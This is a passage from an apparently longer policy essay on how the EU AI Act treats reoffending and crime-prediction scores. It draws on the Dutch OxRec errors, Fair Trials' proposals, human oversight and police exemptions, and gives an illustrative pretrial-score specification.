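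The Dutch probation service failed on that second point with OxRec, the published tool from Oxford. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), explains how the service dropped migration background from the inputs without recalculating the model. Instead, the software gave everyone 30.75 per cent of the value for a migrant, which was the percentage of migrants among the Swedish prisoners in the original data. It also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, including people who had psychoses. Such shortcuts are normal when estimating risk across a whole population, but they produce errors for the individual before the court.

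Finally, a defendant needs reasons he can challenge on appeal. A higher court can correct a judge's decision only if she has written down her reasons. If she merely mentions "a high risk of reoffending", nobody can tell whether she reached that view herself or took it from an AI system.

Legislators accept in *Recital 59* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act that opaque or badly documented police systems could hamper the right of defence and the presumption of innocence. They therefore classified such systems as high-risk, which makes them subject to the general requirements on transparency, accuracy and oversight. Those requirements contain no reference to a case file, an unproven arrest or an appeal.

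### Fair Trials' case for a ban

Fair Trials asked the legislators to prohibit AI that predicts or profiles people's risk of criminal behaviour, whether the police, a judge or a probation officer uses it. It argued that safeguards alone would be insufficient because the data carry discrimination into the system, prediction undermines the presumption of innocence, and nobody can explain the output of some machine-learning systems.

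The objection about opacity applies more narrowly than the others. It applies to neural networks, but OxRec is a published formula, and many other reoffending scores could be published too. The objection about innocence is more serious before trial than after a conviction, because by then a court has established that the person committed a crime.

The argument about data is harder to answer because publishing the formula does not help. A tool trained on crime records also reflects how police and courts behave. Fair Trials reports that 40 per cent of foreign prisoners in Council of Europe states were awaiting trial, compared with 25 per cent of all prisoners. Removing nationality from the inputs may change little, because address or income can stand in for it.

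A dispute about OxRec shows how hard this is to settle without a specific rule. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that the tool's neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service replied that the tool did not ask about ethnicity, and that the neighbourhood score changed the result by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid counted that small effect against the service. Under the Dutch human rights institute's test, an organisation may use a likely stand-in for race only if, among other things, it substantially improves the tool, and a factor with so little effect probably does not. The inspectorate concluded that the service's use of neighbourhood and income was prohibited. It could reach a firm answer because it applied a detailed test for risk profiling. Under the AI Act, it would have had only general duties on data and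 accuracy to apply.

If legislators refused a ban, Fair Trials wanted at least the following:

- independent tests for bias before and during use, with no deployment of a tool that cannot be shown to be non-discriminatory;
- notice to the defendant that a system played a part in his case;
- explanations that the defendant, and not only the court, can understand and use;
- written reasons for each decision, stating how much weight the score had;
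- no trade secrets where the information matters to the defence;
- a clear way to challenge both the decision and the system.

These demands are much more precise than the Commission's text, and the final Act partly meets some of them. But the first demand may amount to a ban in many countries. As Fair Trials acknowledges, most member states do not collect criminal justice data by ethnicity, and some forbid it, so nobody there could produce the required proof. Fair Trials' view of accuracy has a similar effect, because it argues that an "appropriate" level in criminal justice should be no less than certain, and no forecast by software or a judge can achieve that.

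### What a ban would give up

Karayigit and Çelikkaya, in *The Use of AI in Criminal Justice*, report that supporters of these systems argue human decisions can be biased, inconsistent or based on outdated information, and expect software to be faster, fairer and cheaper. The disparities that Fair Trials describes support the criticism of human decisions, since people made most of the decisions behind them.

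Courts would still make predictions if the software were banned. EU law sometimes requires them. A 2011 directive, for example, requires that people prosecuted for or convicted of child sexual abuse be assessed for the danger that they will reoffend. When the Dutch probation service stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, its officers went on estimating the risk of reoffending. Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), a letter to the Dutch parliament, explains that they would use a structured questionnaire, with quality safeguards such as review by a second officer. The service intended to resume using OxRec after correcting it.

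Another advantage of a formula over human judgement is that it can be rerun. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the probation service had installed OxRec with the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners swapped and with a wrong value for drug problems. It estimated by simulation that these errors, together with the two missing factors, put people in the wrong category for general reoffending in about 21 per cent of cases. The category was too low in 14.4 per cent of cases and too high in 6.7 per cent. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid regretted this, but noted that nobody could establish whether the wrong scores had led officers to give different advice, because human judgement cannot be reconstructed afterwards.

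The same episode shows why software can do more damage than a careless judge, who affects only the defendants in her own courtroom. Officers ran OxRec about 43,500 times a year, and the installed version had not worked correctly at any point since 2018. If the simulated rates hold for real cases, it rated about 2,900 people a year too high and 6,300 too low.

A ban would therefore forgo possible gains, though these are mostly unproven so far. The large reductions in jailing and crime that Kleinberg and colleagues reported came from a simulation, and the trial in Dane County found no clear benefit from a score used in real cases. This evidence is a reason to let courts test a tool under controlled conditions, but only a weak reason to let them rely on one that hasn't been tested this way.

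### The ban in the final Act

Article 5(1)(d) of the final Act bans selling or using an AI system to predict whether someone will commit a crime, but only if the prediction rests "solely" on profiling that person or on judging their personality or other characteristics. The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Unlike the high-risk duties, they already bind courts and probation services.

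Profiling means, as in the GDPR, automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict their behaviour. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which do not bind the courts, give examples of banned systems. One is a police system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Another rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score. The Commission also applies the ban to predictions after arrest, including those judges use to decide on pre-trial detention. This partly makes up for the doubt about whether the high-risk list covers a score sold only to judges, since the ban does not depend on that list.

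As the Future of Privacy Forum explains, the ban covers predictions of crimes but not of administrative offences, and the whole Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security. The Commission did not explain how to distinguish national security from policing. A tool used for both must comply with the Act.

The ban also expressly exempts systems that support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The European Commission mainly has in mind cases where a reasonable suspicion already exists. On this reading, the exception covers nearly every defendant, because police should not have arrested them without a reasonable suspicion. The ban would then mainly protect people who are not yet suspected.

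A defence lawyer can read the exception more narrowly. It mentions only a person's involvement in a criminal activity, while a reoffending score supports an assessment of whether he will offend again. Fingerprints on a window, for example, are a fact linked to last month's burglary that helps to show the defendant was involved, but they reveal little about whether he will burgle another house next year. On this reading the exception does not apply, and the score is lawful only if it does not rest "solely" on profiling.

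### When the official keeps the tool legal

That word could refer to the software or to the officer who uses it. OxRec produces its output entirely by automated processing of personal data, which is what profiling means. If the test applies to the output, OxRec may fall under the ban, although the probation service could answer that previous convictions are objective facts and not just traits. If the test applies to the officer's final estimate, any real contribution from her is enough to avoid the ban.

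The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that OxRec appears at first sight to meet the definition of a prohibited system, but treated it as high-risk because officers do not base their final estimate on profiling alone. Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* that using OxRec without human involvement would be a prohibited practice. The officer's contribution therefore makes it legal to use the software, in addition to correcting its mistakes.

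Yet the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid also doubted whether that contribution was always meaningful. Officers had to run OxRec for every suspect or offender, and its result went into their report automatically. The software prompted them for their final judgement straight after showing the score. They could depart from the score if they gave reasons. In a training podcast, the service told them that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin, and suggested making an adjustment where the score was only a point or two below the next category. Officers told the inspectorate that they gave the tool as much weight as their own view and sometimes let it decide doubtful cases, though some also said they could certainly depart from it.

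Officers' final judgements matched OxRec's category in 78 per cent of cases. This does not prove that they deferred to it, since judges in Dane County agreed about 70 per cent of the time with a score they could not see. The inspectorate accepts that it cannot tell what the officers would have concluded without OxRec, because nobody had asked them to record their own estimate first.

So the exception brings back the ambiguity of human oversight, with more serious consequences. A nominal overseer leaves a system poorly supervised under Article 14, but could make it prohibited under Article 5. The European Commission tries to prevent evasion by requiring that anything added to the profile be "real, substantial and meaningful". It also points to a 2022 judgment on airline passenger data, in which the Court of Justice required a person to review each match individually and by objective criteria.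 Both requirements are sensible, but neither specifies how a probation service could prove that its officers meet them. A rule for criminal justice could require officers to write down their own estimate before they see the score, which would give the service evidence of whether they do.

The ban and the high-risk duties also both leave out tools that are not AI. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid decided that three tools for assessing sex offenders, including STATIC-99R, are not AI because people devised their scoring rules. Officers' conclusions matched the results of those tools in 82.1 per cent of cases, more often than they matched OxRec's. The probation service argued that OxRec is not AI either.

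Bijlsma and colleagues show how little separates ordinary statistics from machine learning. One reason to call OxRec's method ordinary statistics is that people choose which facts matter and the algorithm calculates only their weights. But a common method for filtering spam also works within a fixed structure, and computer scientists usually call that machine learning. A defendant's rights should not depend on whether a court prefers the vocabulary of statistics or of computer science. Legislators could avoid the problem by regulating any formula that officials use to predict crime, even one printed on paper.

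### Impact assessments and police exemptions

For tools that are not banned, the final Act also requires deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments under the EU AI Act* (2024), an article on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, traces this duty to the negotiating position that the European Parliament adopted in 2023. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must come before deployment, and it covers the high-risk uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure.

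Article 27, as adopted in 2024, applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to some lenders and insurers. A probation service would have to describe how and how often it will use the tool, who could be affected, what harm they could suffer, how its staff will oversee the tool, and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then normally send the results to the market surveillance authority. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring an assessment of how a score will affect a defendant, rather than whether the product works.

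But the deployer only has to describe the risks. Article 27 does not set a level of harm at which the deployer must abandon the tool, or require it to consult defendants. In similar cases, the deployer can rely on an assessment that someone has already made. Where the new assessment overlaps with an existing data protection assessment, it only complements the existing one, according to the text of the article reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In the Netherlands, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the probation service had never assessed the data protection risks of its four scoring tools, although the law required it to. The service's assessment of its advice process as a whole did not mention algorithms.

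The exemptions for law enforcement will make such failures hard for outsiders to notice. Article 49 of the final Act keeps police and probation tools out of the public part of the EU database and reduces what their deployers must enter. Unlike other public bodies, law enforcement deployers do not have to register a summary of their impact assessment. The exemption does not cover tools that qualify as high-risk only under the entry for courts, so a score sold to judges could appear in the public database while a similar score sold to probation officers does not.

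Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a critical report on police and border AI, attributes many of the exemptions to police lobbying. According to one document that Statewatch obtained, an informal group of senior officers was responsible for changes to the Council's position, including on the mandatory publication of systems in use.

In urgent cases involving public security or an imminent threat to life, Article 46 of the final Act also lets police use a system before anyone has checked its conformity, provided that they request authorisation without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results. Such emergencies will rarely involve a reoffending score, since a court hearing leaves time to complete the required procedures.

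The exemptions affect human oversight less than openness. The only oversight rule with a special exception for police is the one requiring two people to confirm a facial recognition match. The general duties in Articles 14 and 26 apply in full to reoffending scores once they take effect, which may take years for older tools. Before the 2026 amendment, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid expected most of the duties to apply to OxRec only from August 2030, because the tool was already in use.

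A criminal justice rule could keep investigative tools secret and require public registration of any score that a court may see. Members of a drug gang could change their habits if they knew about the software detectives use to track them, but there is little reason to keep secret a reoffending score that a probation officer puts in a court report. Dutch probation officers name OxRec and give its result in every report, and the inspectorate found references to it in 97 published judgments. The Dutch justice ministry also lists its high-risk systems in a public national register.

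### One pretrial score, written out

The following specification is illustrative, with invented numbers, for a tool that estimates the chance that a defendant will commit a violent crime before his trial. It combines proposals from several sources and assumes, as a value judgement, that detaining a harmless person is three times as bad as releasing someone who goes on to offend. With that ratio, the lowest risk that could justify detention is 75 per cent.

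| Term | Question | Possible rule | Proposal behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Who sees what? | At least a day before the hearing, the defence and the judge receive the score, the facts entered, the formula and the test results. | Fair Trials on disclosure; Bordt and colleagues on interpretable models |
| Transparency | Does the installed software match the published formula? | An independent body recalculates a sample of scores every year and after each update. | Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid on verifying software |
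| Accuracy | Who sets the threshold? | The national parliament sets it at 75 per cent and publishes its reasons. | Engel and colleagues on the role of the legislature |
| Accuracy | Which errors are tolerable? | In independent tests, at least 75 of every 100 people above the threshold went on to offend. False positive rates for ethnic groups and for men and women differ by no more than five percentage points. | Fair Trials on bias testing |
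| Oversight | Who may override the score? | Only the judge, who records her own estimate before seeing it. She may always release the defendant, and may never detain him on the score alone. | The feedback approach; the Wisconsin court's limits on COMPAS |
| Oversight | How does the court record this? | The judge states in writing how much weight she gave the score. A judicial council reviews the pattern of decisions each year. | Fair Trials on written reasons; Baum and Laux on layers of oversight |

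The provider would also have to pass van Dijck's test by predicting better than a simple model.

In a hypothetical case, police have charged a man with assault. The judge reads the file and writes down a risk of 50 per cent. The tool gives 78 per cent, which is above the threshold. The man's lawyer sees from the list of inputs that the tool counted two arrests that ended in acquittal. She recalculates the score without them and gets 61 per cent. The prosecutor can no longer cite the score as a reason for detention. He can still argue that the man has threatened a witness, and the judge can detain him for that if the evidence supports it.

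Under the general terms of the Act, the lawyer might have received only the number 78 and the word "high". She would have had no clear right to the formula and no published threshold to compare her own result with. Recalculation could also expose errors that affect many other cases. OxRec's formula was public, yet the errors in the Dutch software went unnoticed for years. A lawyer with the right inputs and a reason to check them might have noticed that the numbers did not match.

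With this threshold, the tool would almost never support detention, a consequence that vague wording hides. Violent crime is rare, and a defendant may wait only a few months for trial, so hardly anyone would have an actual risk of 75 per cent. A parliament that disliked this result could lower the threshold, but it would have to state openly how many harmless people it was willing to jail. That openness also carries a danger, because voters might demand a much lower threshold after a notorious murder. Judges who decide without a published threshold are less exposed to such pressure.

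These rules would be hard to test. Courts would have detained most of the people whom judges thought dangerous, so the test data would leave them out. With so few people above the threshold, it could take years to find out whether three in four offended. If the provider cannot supply enough evidence, the sensible default is to keep the score out of detention hearings, because the state has to justify taking someone's liberty.

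### Medicine and credit

Medical software shows that a vague term can work if other rules provide evidence for judging what it requires. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, a manufacturer must justify its level of clinical evidence, which must be "appropriate" to the device and its purpose. Article 15 of the draft AI Act uses the same word. But under the medical rules, an outside body examines most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and the manufacturer must keep collecting clinical data once doctors are using the product. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days.

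No EU law requires comparable evidence for a reoffending score. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the Dutch probation service had OxRec checked on Dutch data before introducing it, but not afterwards. The developers had calculated its weights from data on Swedish prisoners released between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch also applied it to suspects who had never been to prison. They also defined 11 of its 13 factors differently from the original, for example by counting volunteering as work. With regular clinical-style follow-up, people would probably have questioned these differences much earlier.

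The medical model only partly applies to criminal justice. If software wrongly suspects a tumour, a biopsy will usually reveal the mistake, but no comparable test shows that a detention was needless. Criminal justice can still borrow the demand for evidence about results. The rules could require a provider to support a trial like the one in Dane County and show that courts decide better with the tool than without it, not just that its scores rank people well.

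Medicine has detailed rules on evidence, but it has made less progress on oversight and has not settled what a human overseer must do. Meszaros, Minari and Huys (2022), in *The future regulation of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare services*, give the example of software that decides whether a patient with COVID-19 can leave hospital. Data protection law generally forbids the software to decide alone, but allows it to support a doctor whose involvement is meaningful. The researchers report that the amount of oversight this requires is still debated, but that it must be more than routine approval.

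Consumer credit has clearer rules about data than criminal justice does. According to the European Commission, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess borrowers using relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and finances. Lenders may not use sensitive data, such as health records, or information from social networks. No similar EU law lists the facts that a reoffending score may use, so probation services have less clear guidance on whether, for example, a defendant's neighbourhood may count against him in court.

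### Welfare and migration

People who depend on welfare have less protection than patients or borrowers. The final Act lists systems that decide eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, so its general requirements will apply to them. But no EU law specifies what evidence a government needs before it uses a fraud score, or which facts the score may include.

The European Commission gives an example that resembles the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority uses a score based partly on low income and dual nationality to select parents for investigation, then stops their payments and demands the money back, which drives many families into severe hardship. The Commission treats this as prohibited social scoring. Whether the ban applies can depend on whether the treatment is "disproportionate", another term open to interpretation. National courts have had to decide what is lawful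 after governments had already introduced the systems. A Dutch court ruled a fraud detection system called SyRI unlawful in 2020, and Poland abandoned a tool for profiling unemployed people after a ruling that it was unconstitutional.

How a country classifies an offence can also determine which rules apply. If national law treats a false benefit claim as a crime, software that predicts it solely from profiling falls under the crime-prediction ban. If the claim is an administrative offence, that ban does not apply, even though the claimant may lose the same amount of money. The ban on social scoring might still apply.

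Migration has the weakest protections of these fields. A person facing deportation may have as much at stake as a defendant, but the European Court of Human Rights has held since 2000 that the Convention's right to a fair trial does not cover decisions on the entry, stay or deportation of foreigners. Other rights, including the EU Charter's right to an effective remedy, fill only part of the gap. The AI Act treats many migration tools as high-risk but keeps their registration out of public view. Statewatch adds that the EU's large migration and police databases are exempt from the Act until 2030, and that an EU agency is building tools to profile travellers.

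These comparisons suggest that not every field could add its own detail to the general terms. Medicine can because it has regulators, trials and routine reporting of failures. Criminal justice has no comparable testing system, but it has judges, defence lawyers and appeals. Welfare and migration authorities have less of both, so the general terms are likely to mean least where people have the fewest other ways to object.

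### The cost of separate rules

If criminal justice has separate rules, it will be unclear whether some tools fall under them. Amsterdam drew up its Top400 list with both police and social services. If the police had to disclose how a score works and the social services did not, the city could leave the scoring to the social services and send the police only the names. A company might also sell a sentencing tool as a treatment planner. Rules for criminal justice would therefore have to apply whenever a court or the police receive a score, whoever calculated it.

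Providers would also face higher costs. A small company that sells one formula in ten countries might have to meet ten thresholds and pass ten sets of tests, and some small companies would leave the market. Large firms can absorb such costs more easily, so detailed rules could leave courts with fewer suppliers. For reoffending scores, this matters less than for most products, because a good public formula may be about as accurate as a commercial one, and a ministry or university can maintain it.

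Much of the fragmentation already exists because each country has its own rules on bail, sentencing and parole. The same score has different consequences in Portugal and Finland, whatever the AI Act requires. A rule about how a judge may use a score would add to criminal procedure without changing the product requirements that the Act was meant to unify. The general Act could remain a common minimum for how companies build and document their tools.

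The EU could set part of the rule itself. It has adopted directives on the presumption of innocence and on access to the case file, which set minimum standards that member states may exceed. Legislators could amend the directive on case files to state expressly that defendants may inspect any risk score, the facts behind it and the formula. Defendants in every participating country would then get the same basic disclosure, and each parliament could still decide how much risk justifies detention.
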